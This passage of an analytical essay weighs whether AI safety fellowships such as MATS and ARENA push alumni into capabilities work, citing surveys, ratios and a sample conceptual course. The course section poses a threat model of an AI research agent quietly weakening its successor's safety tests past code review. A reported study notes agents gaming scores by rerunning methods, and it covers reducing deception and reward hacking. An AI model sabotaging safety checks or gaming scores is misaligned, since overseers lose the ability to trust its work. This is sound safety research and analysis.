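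Hands-on fellowships mostly train Iterators, whom technical organisations still wanted most in late 2025. This is largely because one Connector typically founds an organisation around a new idea, and nearly everyone the organisation hires afterwards is an Iterator. Employers also still saw a need for bootcamp-style technical training, which supports the case for ARENA.

Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Replying to a reader, MATS said that labs still want Iterators but expect AI largely to replace those skills within a few years. Labs would now prefer a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least an Iterator with exceptional research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions and scope them well without guidance. Demand for Amplifiers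 was growing too, especially in governance.

MATS thinks that training Connectors, who set research agendas, may be worth more to the field than training more Iterators to work on existing ones. That could be true even if few employers advertise for Connectors, because one Connector with a good idea can create jobs for a dozen Iterators. But if a fellowship trained 100 Connectors, few organisations would be looking for that many new agendas.

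The same reader had asked what would happen if the jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers never appeared, and whether anyone had checked the 2024 predictions. MATS had not checked them formally, so they remain employers' guesses about their own future needs. MATS had the impression that the archetypes had held up while the emphasis shifted, and it suggested checking again in two years.

### What automation does to junior work

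Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that in three years AI had "completely changed" how they worked. They were moving towards agents that build entire software features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents than junior engineers, because they could see when the code was badly designed and explain what to fix. Juniors tended to accept whatever the agent wrote, and colleagues later had to rewrite the tangled code.

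Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They expected more demand for research taste, strategic judgement, the ability to direct AI systems, and work that depends on dealing with people. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard new recruits have to meet.

Employers short of mentors have a motive to hope for this, since agents don't need career planning or weekly meetings. But their account of senior and junior engineers describes what they had already seen, and it matches Anthropic's job advertisements, where years of engineering count for more than knowledge of any particular method.

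If the employers are right, part of the subsidy argument will weaken over time, because a bootcamp that teaches standard RL loops and evaluations will give safety and capabilities teams little that an agent couldn't. Judgement would then be the valuable skill to teach, although capabilities teams might want it just as much. The older skills are still in demand for now, and a fellow hired as an Iterator in 2026 could do a good deal of work before demand falls as far as employers expect.

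### Practice on production code

When MATS asked what fellows lacked, employers named research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. Fellows also lacked a sense of how carefully to write code in different situations. A script for one afternoon's experiment needs less care than a tool colleagues will use for years.

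Governance employers complained instead that many technically strong candidates didn't know which government agencies exist or how officials make policy. MATS recommends placing those fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. These placements are also practical training, but they would be little help to someone who wanted to make a model better at coding.

MATS proposes giving technical fellows access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases. Fellows would submit changes for review, work with infrastructure they hadn't built, and deal with the problems that arise when many people edit the same software. Anthropic's ML systems workstream already offers similar work. Its possible projects include adding support for new kinds of AI chip to an open-source project and building infrastructure for other fellows.

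Adopting this proposal would increase skill transfer by giving fellows practice in the lower rows of the ARENA comparison, where inexperience now makes them less useful to a lab's production teams. A few months of practice could not replace years in industry, but it might be enough to make a promising fellow worth training. Safety organisations told MATS that they need the same skills, so a programme that left them out to avoid helping the labs would also send safety teams less capable engineers.

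## How many alumni move to capabilities work, and how much it matters

Published estimates of the share of alumni in capabilities work range from 1% to 10%, and the true share for technical fellowships is probably nearer the top of that range. How much this matters is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good that one safety researcher does, and nobody has measured that.

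### MATS's 2024 survey

The lowest figure, 1.4%, comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024). MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and only 72 of them (46%) responded. One respondent reported working on capabilities, while 49% were working on AI alignment or control in a job or internship and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

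MATS first listed five alumni in capabilities work, which would be 7% of 72, but later published an erratum. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24. Another two had first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, and MATS described their jobs only for transparency. Adding those two to the remaining one would give three out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS thought this would mislead, because several other alumni had also replied in September or later and a fair count would have to include them too.

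One of the three remaining people said they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage where a model first learns to predict text. Another said they worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third said they were involved with "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. Only the first job is clearly capabilities work, and MATS did not say which of the three people made up the 1.4%.

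The roughly 85 people who didn't answer matter more than the erratum. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities work, the true share for the four programmes would have been about 6%. People who have left safety have less reason to fill in a survey from a safety programme. MATS similarly warned that the 123 replies to its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

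Some alumni were also struggling to get into the labs at the time of the survey. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most fellows in that group hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of one who had planned to and succeeded. Presumably most of them wanted safety jobs. If labs were not hiring them even for those, a low figure for capabilities work may partly reflect a lack of offers.

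### Eight to one

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave a much higher figure in a 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay in which Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, encourages people to start and run such programmes. Kidd wrote that, according to MATS's long-term career data, eight alumni worked in safety roles for each one in a capabilities role.

MATS has said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If Kidd's ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities covers the same people, about 10% were in capabilities work and another 10% were doing something else. The capabilities share could not be much higher at that ratio, because it would be 11% even if every alumnus worked in either safety or capabilities.

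*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years. If 10% of them work on capabilities, that is about 45 people, or between five and six for each of the eight programmes MATS had run by the end of 2025. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) called even one to five per cohort very unlikely. Cohorts have grown since then, which explains some of the difference, but MATS still seems to have sent more people into capabilities work than its leadership once expected.

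Kidd gave the ratio without listing the jobs or defining a capabilities role, so readers cannot check how MATS classified someone who does both safety and capabilities work. But MATS has no obvious motive to exaggerate this number. It had also said after the 2024 survey that it was looking up where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, which should cover many people who don't answer surveys.

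### Nine fellowships on LinkedIn

Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* provides a third estimate, this one from outside MATS, based on 647 LinkedIn profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay extracted the data with AI tools, used personal judgement to decide what counted as safety work, and described the results as directional.

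When a reader asked how many alumni had capabilities jobs at the labs creating the risks, Clay replied that 4.5% of alumni, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety.

| | MATS survey, 2024 | MATS career data, 2026 | LinkedIn profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 72 of about 157 alumni | Not stated | 647, perhaps a third to a half of the total |
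| Who classified the jobs | The alumni | MATS | Clay, with AI tools |
| Share in safety | 78%, including independent researchers | About 80% | About 80% |
| Share in capabilities | 1.4% | About 10%, inferred from eight to one | 4.5%, counting all non-safety staff at frontier labs |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between 4.5% and 10% could come from the mix of fellowships. GovAI, Talos and IAPS, which account for 192 of the profiles, mainly train people for governance work, and few of their fellows could get a job training models. If none of the 30 people came from these three programmes, the rate among everyone else would be about 6.6%. If all 30 came from MATS, the rate for MATS would be nearly 14%. Clay's data are therefore compatible with Kidd's ratio.

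Clay's category also differs from capabilities work. It includes anyone at a frontier lab who is not on a safety team, such as a policy adviser or a recruiter, but excludes someone who builds RL environments at a startup and sells them to the same lab. The first difference raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether alumni work on safety or capabilities. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to work on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone who saw only that title on LinkedIn couldn't tell the job from one in pretraining. The survey avoided this problem by letting alumni classify themselves, but people who joined a fellowship to make AI safer may be reluctant to tick "capabilities". MATS told a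 reader that alumni on labs' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", and that some had ticked both categories.

Like surveys, LinkedIn searches miss some alumni. A commenter on Clay's analysis pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay had found. Some of the missing people may have left AI safety and dropped MATS from their profiles because it meant little to their new employers. Others may be senior safety researchers who removed it to get fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first explanation more likely. If so, 4.5% is too low.

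None of the three counts covers ARENA, the bootcamp whose exercises are closest to a lab's everyday engineering. The Anthropic Fellows programme, the fellowship most likely to lead to a job at a lab, is also missing from Clay's nine fellowships. From 2026 it recruited some of its fellows for capabilities projects. There is no published figure for the share of alumni from either programme who move to capabilities work.

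Eight to one is the best available figure for MATS because it is the most recent and probably depends least on who chose to reply.

### The argument from neglectedness

A reader commenting on Bergal's essay asked how far such programmes create pipelines into capabilities work and bring powerful AI closer. Another reader replied with a hypothetical example. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each field, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The reader considered it very pessimistic to assume that half the trainees would go into capabilities work.

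The example's reasoning is that safety is more neglected, so each additional person makes more difference there. But the ratio of capabilities to safety people is an extremely lenient test. A programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and only 100 into safety would also improve the ratio, from 10:1 to about 9.9:1, though few donors to AI safety would be pleased with that result.

A stricter test compares the good done with the harm done. Suppose a programme adds $S$ safety researchers, each of whom does an amount of good $v$, and $C$ capabilities researchers, each of whom does an amount of harm $h$. It does more good than harm if:

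$$S v > C h, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{h}{v} < \frac{S}{C}$$

If eight alumni do safety work for every one who does capabilities work ($S/C = 8$), the programme breaks even when one capabilities researcher does as much harm as eight safety researchers do good. If the harm is smaller, the programme is worth having even though some alumni move to capabilities work.

Kidd has estimated this exchange rate twice. In 2023, Kidd thought that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy progress left to make and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". In the 2026 comment, Kidd put the rate closer to 1 to 100, though 1 to 10 still seemed reasonable. Eight safety researchers would then offset 40 to 80 capabilities researchers at the old rate and about 800 at the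 new one. MATS produces only one capabilities researcher for every eight in safety, far fewer than those eight would offset at either rate.

These estimates, though, are the judgements of one person, Kidd, who runs the programme. Kidd did not show why the estimate had changed by a factor of 10 or more. Growth in the industry might explain some of the change. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that frontier AI companies had grown two- or threefold a year since 2022, while research talent in AI safety was growing only 1.25-fold a year. Over three years, those rates would make the companies 8 to 27 times as large and the safety field about twice as large. Compared with an extra person in safety, an extra person in capabilities would then add proportionally much less than before.

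A bigger problem is that the exchange rates are for the median capabilities researcher. They include a discount for wasted effort, such as work on image generators of little use, and this discount hardly applies to alumni who join a frontier lab's pretraining team. If one of these alumni speeds up AI as much as 20 median capabilities researchers do, then at the 2023 rate that person does as much harm as two to four safety researchers do good. This is still below the break-even point of eight, but by a factor of two to four instead of 40 or more. At the 2026 rate, the same person's harm is still below break-even by a factor of 40.

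One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If that is right, their safety work will do less good than programme organisers hope, but those who move to capabilities will also make less difference there.

### What alumni would have done otherwise

The calculation so far assumes that every one of these people is in their current job because of the programme. Kidd's first defence in 2023 was that most scholars would have ended up working in AI or machine learning regardless. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. On this view, someone who joins a pretraining team after MATS was probably heading for a similar job anyway.

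A doctoral student in machine learning would plausibly have worked in AI without the fellowship. This is less likely for a physicist or a mathematician, who might have gone into finance or stayed at a university. "Working in AI" also covers many jobs that have no effect on frontier models. A data scientist who would otherwise have spent a career predicting demand for groceries adds to capabilities work by joining a frontier lab, even though both jobs count as working in AI.

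The defence has another difficulty, because while some alumni would have reached a lab without MATS, others may have reached a safety organisation without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen on safety research might well have found another way into it, in which case the programme deserves less credit for the eight in safety as well as less blame for the one in capabilities work.

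The table shows how much this matters for 90 alumni, 80 working in safety and 10 in capabilities. The last column gives the break-even point, which was eight in the calculation above.

| What would have happened without the programme | Change in safety researchers | Change in capabilities researchers | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 90 would have worked in either field | +80 | +10 | 8 |
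| 60 would have done safety work; the rest neither | +20 | +10 | 2 |
| 60 of the 80, and all 10 of the others, would have done safety work | +10 | +10 | 1 |
| 60 would have done safety work and 30 capabilities work | +20 | −20 | None |

In the last row, the programme moves 20 people from capabilities to safety, so it does net good however harmful capabilities work is. Kidd's defence implies roughly this situation. In the third row, the programme draws ten people out of safety, perhaps by introducing them to lab staff or making them employable at labs. If, as guessed earlier, a pretraining researcher does as much harm as two to four safety researchers do good, the programme would do net harm. The same alumni in the same jobs can therefore support opposite conclusions about the programme.

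The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* provides a little evidence about which row is closest. One respondent thought that staying in a job as a machine learning engineer would have made them a better engineer than MATS did. MATS drew that person away from industry for at least a while. Another said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. The survey also found that 78% of alumni who were asked about their publications thought the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is evidence that the programme changes what people produce, but it is limited because the 78% includes people who answered only "possibly", and the question was about publications rather than careers.

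Bergal has broader evidence that programmes influence careers. In 2023 Bergal's grantmaking team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked, without prompting, for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. University groups were the most common, at 25%. MATS, which was still new in the years that mattered most for the survey, got 2%.

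Bergal warns that the answers may be skewed, since the team recruited some respondents through organisations it funded, and respondents knew who was asking. A more basic limitation for measuring movement is that the sample consists of people who were working on risks or likely to do so, so it would have missed most people who did a bootcamp and then went to build models. The survey is reasonable evidence that programmes bring people into safety, but it provides almost no evidence of how many they bring into capabilities.

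Clay calls the counterfactual "The Golden Egg" and has asked for help finding it. A fellowship could start by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, which ARENA's surveys don't do, and checking a few years later how many in each group work in safety and how many in capabilities. If similar shares of both groups worked in capabilities, the subsidy argument would lose most of its force for that programme. The comparison would work best across several fellowships, because a rate of 1.4% or even 10% amounts to only a handful of people per cohort. It also would not measure the effect on the strongest fellows, who were well above the cut-off.

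### A better ratio and faster progress

A programme can improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers and still bring dangerous AI closer. In the reader's example, 500 extra people make the capabilities field 5% larger. If dangerous AI were otherwise ten years away and progress sped up in proportion to the number of researchers, it would arrive nearly six months sooner.

The safety field gets 50% more people for those nine and a half years, which gives about 14,300 person-years of work, compared with 10,000 without the programme. This helps a lot if the world needs a certain amount of safety research before that date, but extra researchers may not make up for the lost months if legislatures need time to pass laws or countries need time to negotiate.

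The trade looks much better if eight alumni join safety for every one who joins capabilities, instead of one for one. Of 1,000 alumni, 111 would then join capabilities and 889 would join safety. AI would arrive about six weeks sooner, and the amount of safety work would nearly double. Six weeks is probably an overestimate, because a lab's progress also depends on computing power, and because someone else could have done many of the 111 jobs nearly as well.

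How much a lost month matters also depends on who would have used it. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd argued that if ChatGPT had come a year or two later, the extra safety research would have been fairly insignificant, because the field was so small. Many researchers joined only after ChatGPT made the subject hard to ignore, and some of their research needs more capable models than existed before. This is a decent argument about 2022, but it is less reassuring now, because the fellowships have helped build a larger field and more people could use an extra month.

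### Safety work that speeds up deployment

The counts include everyone on a safety team as a gain for safety. One commenter under Bergal's essay objected that some of this work may belong on the capabilities side. The commenter distinguished methods that align today's models from methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. The commenter argued that the first kind speeds up capabilities by making models reliable enough to sell, and may never lead to the second. The commenter no longer held the most extreme version of this view but knew people who did.

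If the commenter is right about even some alumni, the break-even harm falls quickly. In the earlier example, 80 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If a quarter of the 80 do work that is, on balance, as harmful as a capabilities job, the split becomes 60 to 30, and the break-even harm falls from eight to two. If half of them do, the split is 40 to 50, and the programme does net harm even on fairly mild assumptions about capabilities work.

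The difficulty is that most safety work doesn't seem "as harmful as a capabilities job". A probe that screens Claude's conversations more cheaply may let Anthropic release a model a little earlier or charge a little less for it. But it doesn't make the next model better at research, so it would be strange to count its builder the same as a member of a pretraining team. Getting from eight to two would require a quarter of all safety alumni to do work with much larger side effects than most of the safety work described so far. RLHF may have had side effects that large, but it is hard to find a second example.

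Kidd also thinks that making safe models commercially attractive is valuable in its own right. Customers won't accept a much worse model just because it is safer, but they might accept a slightly worse one. Researchers call this loss of performance the alignment tax. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that once one company shows a safer model can compete, governments and insurers can press the others to match it. This argument supports some of the work that the commenter distrusts, but it depends on regulators applying that pressure. In the same interview, Kidd described the current race between labs as very reckless.

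### Founders

Averages can mislead if a few people matter far more than the rest. Another commenter under Bergal's essay pointed out that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people to work on existential risk from AI. The commenter thought that if those efforts are to blame for the three companies, building the field has probably done far more harm than good, and no ratio of employees could make up for helping to start the race.

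Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone counting harms that broadly must count benefits the same way, including a long public record of people worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and a community that the rest of the world now consults about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

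Bergal agreed with much of this, but argued that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up the labs should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe, and that a world without either would probably be worse off. Bergal did not think the acceleration had been large enough for that slower world to gain much useful time, and thought it would be facing the same risks "more blindly". Bergal expected the movement's future effect on the pace of AI to be much smaller, because so much money and interest now come into the field from people who have never heard of the safety movement. For most programmes, Bergal thought the benefit of having more people work on catastrophic risks would far outweigh the harm from acceleration.

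The last of these points is the strongest, because it concerns what funders can still change. A fellowship in 2026 cannot affect whether OpenAI was founded, but it could still produce the founder of a smaller company that matters. In a comment on Kidd's post about founders, one critic named Mechanize, which makes RL environments, directly after the three big labs as a central example of a company founded by people from AI safety. The critic expected that encouraging young people to start AI safety organisations would usually lead to vaguely safety-related RL environments for sale to labs.

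In response, Kidd reported knowing of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that selling environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. The market has grown since then. Neither Kidd nor the critic established how many founders of the startups or the safety organisations had been through a fellowship.

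MATS also produces exceptional cases on the safety side. It reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. The best known is probably Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research agenda and met some of its first staff.

If the 80% holds for all 446 MATS alumni, about 360 of them work in safety. By a crude count, one alumnus could offset them all by founding a capabilities company with 360 employees. But without that company, most of those employees would have worked for some other AI company, and investors would have put much of the money into a competitor. The founder is responsible only for the difference, which could be small for the tenth company in a crowded market and very large for the first to try something new. A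 single founder is therefore a real risk, but counting alumni can't show how large it is.

### Judging programmes by the jobs they lead to

In the same discussion, Habryka said that some field-building work is predictably very good for the world and some is predictably very bad. Asked how to tell them apart, Habryka offered a rough test that depends more on the incentives alumni face after a programme than on how many have the right job title. It is a bad sign if most of them go to places where the incentives favour "building more powerful AI systems and/or becoming personally more powerful", and a good sign if their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

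Some people look very different under Habryka's test than in the counts above. Gabriel Wu, whom Bergal interviewed, took part in REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. His job would fall under safety in every count here. Under Habryka's test, the result would depend on what OpenAI rewards and what an employee there can say about the risks without penalty.

Salaries, company shares and the wish to be useful to colleagues can all encourage alumni to move to capabilities work, even years after a survey has recorded them as safety researchers. A safety researcher may also move to a production team through internal hiring. The critic of Kidd's post added that labs have pressured large numbers of people to understate the risks from AI. If so, an alumnus can do harm at a lab without working on capabilities.

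The same critic thought that a programme that wants strong applicants and good placements will drift towards training the machine learning researchers companies want, because those companies have the most money and the most prestigious jobs. Kidd agreed that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, and less about whether they understand AI strategy, but regarded this as "a feature, not a bug". The critic also claimed that half of the fellows could not really explain by the end why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd thought this was wrong, but neither had data. Such data would be useful because a fellow who joined mainly for the machine learning has less reason to turn down a capabilities job.

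One commenter on Bergal's essay was more hopeful about alumni who move to capabilities work, because they know more about safety than their new colleagues and may be quicker to take warning signs seriously and change direction. But they may also use what they learned from safety research to make models more capable. The commenter guessed that the benefit was larger than the harm, but gave no evidence.

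Habryka's test has a drawback, because some safety work can only happen inside a lab. Somebody has to decide whether a new model is safe to release, and that decision will not improve if everyone who cares about it works elsewhere. The test also gives less reason to criticise the fellowships than it first seems to. By Clay's rough count, most alumni who work in safety are at nonprofits, so the objection about labs' incentives applies to a minority of them. It would apply to a far larger share of graduates from a lab's own programme, such as Anthropic's, where a quarter to a half of fellows in past cohorts received full-time offers.

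## Curricula built on conceptual or independent research

Critics who want fellowships to do less for frontier labs often propose that fellows do conceptual rather than hands-on work, and that independent researchers and funders, rather than the labs, choose the questions and fund the research. A programme can make either change without the other.

| | Agenda and funding from a frontier lab | Agenda and funding from elsewhere |
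|---|---|---|
| Hands-on | An Anthropic fellow trains a model to misbehave and tests whether safety training removes the behaviour | A MATS fellow works out how to test models for deception, as Marius Hobbhahn did before founding Apollo Research |
| Conceptual | A lab employee decides how much hacking ability should trigger stronger safeguards | A mathematician in MATS's agent foundations stream tries to define when people can justifiably trust an AI system |

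Teaching conceptual research is meant to limit skill transfer. Having someone other than a lab set the agenda is meant to limit movement into labs, because it keeps fellows away from lab recruiters and from the incentives that worried Habryka. An independent bootcamp that taught GRPO would still produce people who could train models for a lab, and a lab that ran a four-month conceptual fellowship could still use that time to decide whom to hire.

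### What conceptual programmes have tried

Refine was an incubator for independent researchers that Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran in 2022. Participants received three months' pay to find a new conceptual approach to alignment, develop it far enough to try, and look for funding to continue. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, wanted people with their own, radically different research agendas rather than more recruits for the established ones.

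According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, many people stayed out of the field because they mistakenly believed they needed to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. The real obstacle it identifies is a lack of feedback. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, offered little feedback to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. Most useful feedback came from other researchers, whom beginners usually didn't know. ARENA's exercises avoid this problem because they come with tests.

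Refine had only one cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published a few weeks after the cohort finished, announced no plans for another, because aiming fully at the original target would have taken more effort and MATS was already expanding conceptual research and seemed willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas. Outside critics later took the lack of a second cohort to mean that Refine had not achieved its goals. One cohort is too few to judge the approach by. When a reader asked whether anyone had statistics on programmes meant to produce conceptual researchers, Shimi knew of none.

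MATS then stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. By summer 2026 it stood for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and theory was one track among several. In 2023 MATS still taught all its scholars some methods that suit conceptual work. They learned to identify threat models and to reason backwards from a good outcome to the research that would help bring it about. They also practised "builder/breaker", in which one person proposes a solution, another describes a situation where it would fail, and the builder tries to repair it.

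The AFFINE alignment seminar, an intensive retreat, relied on participants tutoring one another. They looked for new ways to frame the alignment problem and studied its most fundamental difficulties. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a typical day. A participant talks to a mentor about research methods before dinner and plans to read some papers afterwards, but an argument starts at a whiteboard instead, about active inference (a theory of perception and action) and embeddedness (an agent being part of the world it reasons about). The evening ends with increasingly strange variants of chess. Such a day may well lead to a good idea, but an organiser would struggle to say what anyone had learned.

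Some programmes look for people who already have expertise. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, brings in researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in living things and societies. Iliad and Dovetail focus on mathematical alignment and agent foundations. A working mathematician who joins one of them already has technical training that a five-week course could not supply.

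### A sample five-week course

A course for beginners could take its methods from these programmes and include enough coding for participants to read empirical papers critically. The table compares one possible version of such a course with ARENA's timetable for summer 2026.

| Week | Conceptual course | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a small transformer, fine-tune a model with an existing library, run an evaluation and calculate its error | Neural network fundamentals (optional) |
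| 2 | Write threat models and try to break other people's | Transformers and interpretability |
| 3 | Formal theory: probability, decision theory and simple games | Reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Criticise papers and proposals, then choose a question | Evaluations |
| 5 | Answer the question in writing and defend the answer | Capstone project |

Participants would write code on seven of the 25 days, five in week 1 and one each in weeks 2 and 4.

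In week 2, a participant might ask whether an AI agent that does research for a lab could quietly weaken the safety tests for its successor. The agent would have to try, get past code review, and make a change that nobody noticed before release. If the participant gives these steps probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the overall chance is 0.6%. Another participant would then look for errors in the estimate. For example, the same gap in the lab's procedures might let a change through both code review and the later checks, in which case 30% is too low for the last step. On the coding day, the pair could test part of the argument by hiding a flaw in evaluation code and measuring how often a model notices it.

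An exercise for week 3 could use a simplified version of the off-switch game, a well-known model of human oversight. Suppose an AI assistant has a plan that is worth +10 to its user with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $10(2p-1)$. If the assistant asks first, the user can stop the plan, which is worth 0, but the user misjudges plans with probability $e$. A good plan then goes ahead with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so the expected value of asking is:

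$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Asking is better than acting when $p-e > 2p-1$, which simplifies to:

$$e < 1-p$$

Asking the user is worthwhile only if the user's error rate is lower than the chance that the plan is bad. If the plan has a 60% chance of being good, the user has to be wrong less than 40% of the time. If the chance is 99%, asking a user who is wrong 2% of the time is slightly worse than acting. The algebra takes a few minutes, but seeing what the model leaves out is harder. An overconfident assistant would overestimate $p$, the chance that the plan is good, and ask too rarely. The calculation also assumes that the assistant is trying to do what is good for the user.

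In week 4, participants would read how an experiment worked, write down the result they expected, and then read the findings. They would also rank research proposals and argue about the rankings before choosing a question of their own.

This course drops DQN and PPO, the RLHF and RLVR exercises, most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders, and nearly all of ARENA's practice in building agents. Graduates could read a paper on reward hacking and notice that its error bars were too narrow, but they couldn't be expected to debug the training run behind it. The course also doesn't specify who sets the agenda, so a lab could run it in its own offices and steer participants towards its own questions.

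### Whether labs want conceptual skill

The course would reduce the subsidy to capabilities work only if labs had little use for what it taught. That is true of some of the subject matter, since few companies would pay for a theorem about justified trust. But the abilities people develop while working on such theorems are much more useful to employers. Anthropic lists mathematics among the suitable backgrounds for its RL fellows, and the employers MATS interviewed named research taste as perhaps the most essential skill.

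Hands-on programmes also select for judgement. Many of the empirical streams in MATS's summer 2026 cohort tested applicants by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of MATS's selection data, reports that about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who reached that stage took the test. Applicants who misused AI tools could be marked "Cheated".

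*Can we safely automate alignment research*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, argues that companies that want AI to do science will face market pressure to make it good at conceptual work. Ordinary experimental science depends on such work, because researchers constantly have to ask whether a test measures what they think it measures. The argument is about AI systems, but it applies equally to the people a lab hires.

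Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one part of this skill, designing experiments and interpreting their results. They gave people and models the same AI research problems and had a separate AI agent write all the code. They scored participants with a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing different researchers need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor and someone else needs 20, the second person has a multiplier of 2. A team with that multiplier would reach the same result in half the time on the same hardware, which is what a capabilities team wants.

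A conceptual course would therefore make its graduates less useful to a lab in their first month, but perhaps not after a few years. It could still reduce movement into capabilities work by changing what they want to do. If many fellows can't explain why AI might threaten humanity, as the critic of Kidd's post claimed, then several weeks of threat modelling might give more of them a reason to turn down a capabilities job.

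The case for teaching judgement also depends on a forecast that AI will take over carrying out research while people continue to make the research decisions. Two studies from August 2026, both connected to the Anthropic Fellows programme, tested different parts of that forecast.

### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and post the score for the other agents to build on. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

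For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

Here $b$ is the model's score before training and $s$ its score afterwards. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. Three results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so a method had to work on every benchmark to do well. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

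Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. Each person had already written a paper on at least one of the study's ten problems and had up to eight hours to develop a method. Together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

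Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $128, at roughly $4 an hour each for use of the model. This was less than the $150 each researcher received for one hour, though the $128 excludes the cost of the processors used for training.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good it was. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those failures. With the agents' winning methods, scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and passed the check only because the test was too small to rule out chance.

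Two other results are harder to explain by the researchers having had only one attempt. The best methods also reduced bad behaviour on benchmarks the agents had never seen. When Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which the agents could change or abandon, those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

This counts against the expectation that people will supply the ideas while AI does the experiments. The researchers contributed ideas rather than code, and the agents didn't need those ideas. People still chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, and decided what counted as cheating. The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

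### Judging proposals without a score

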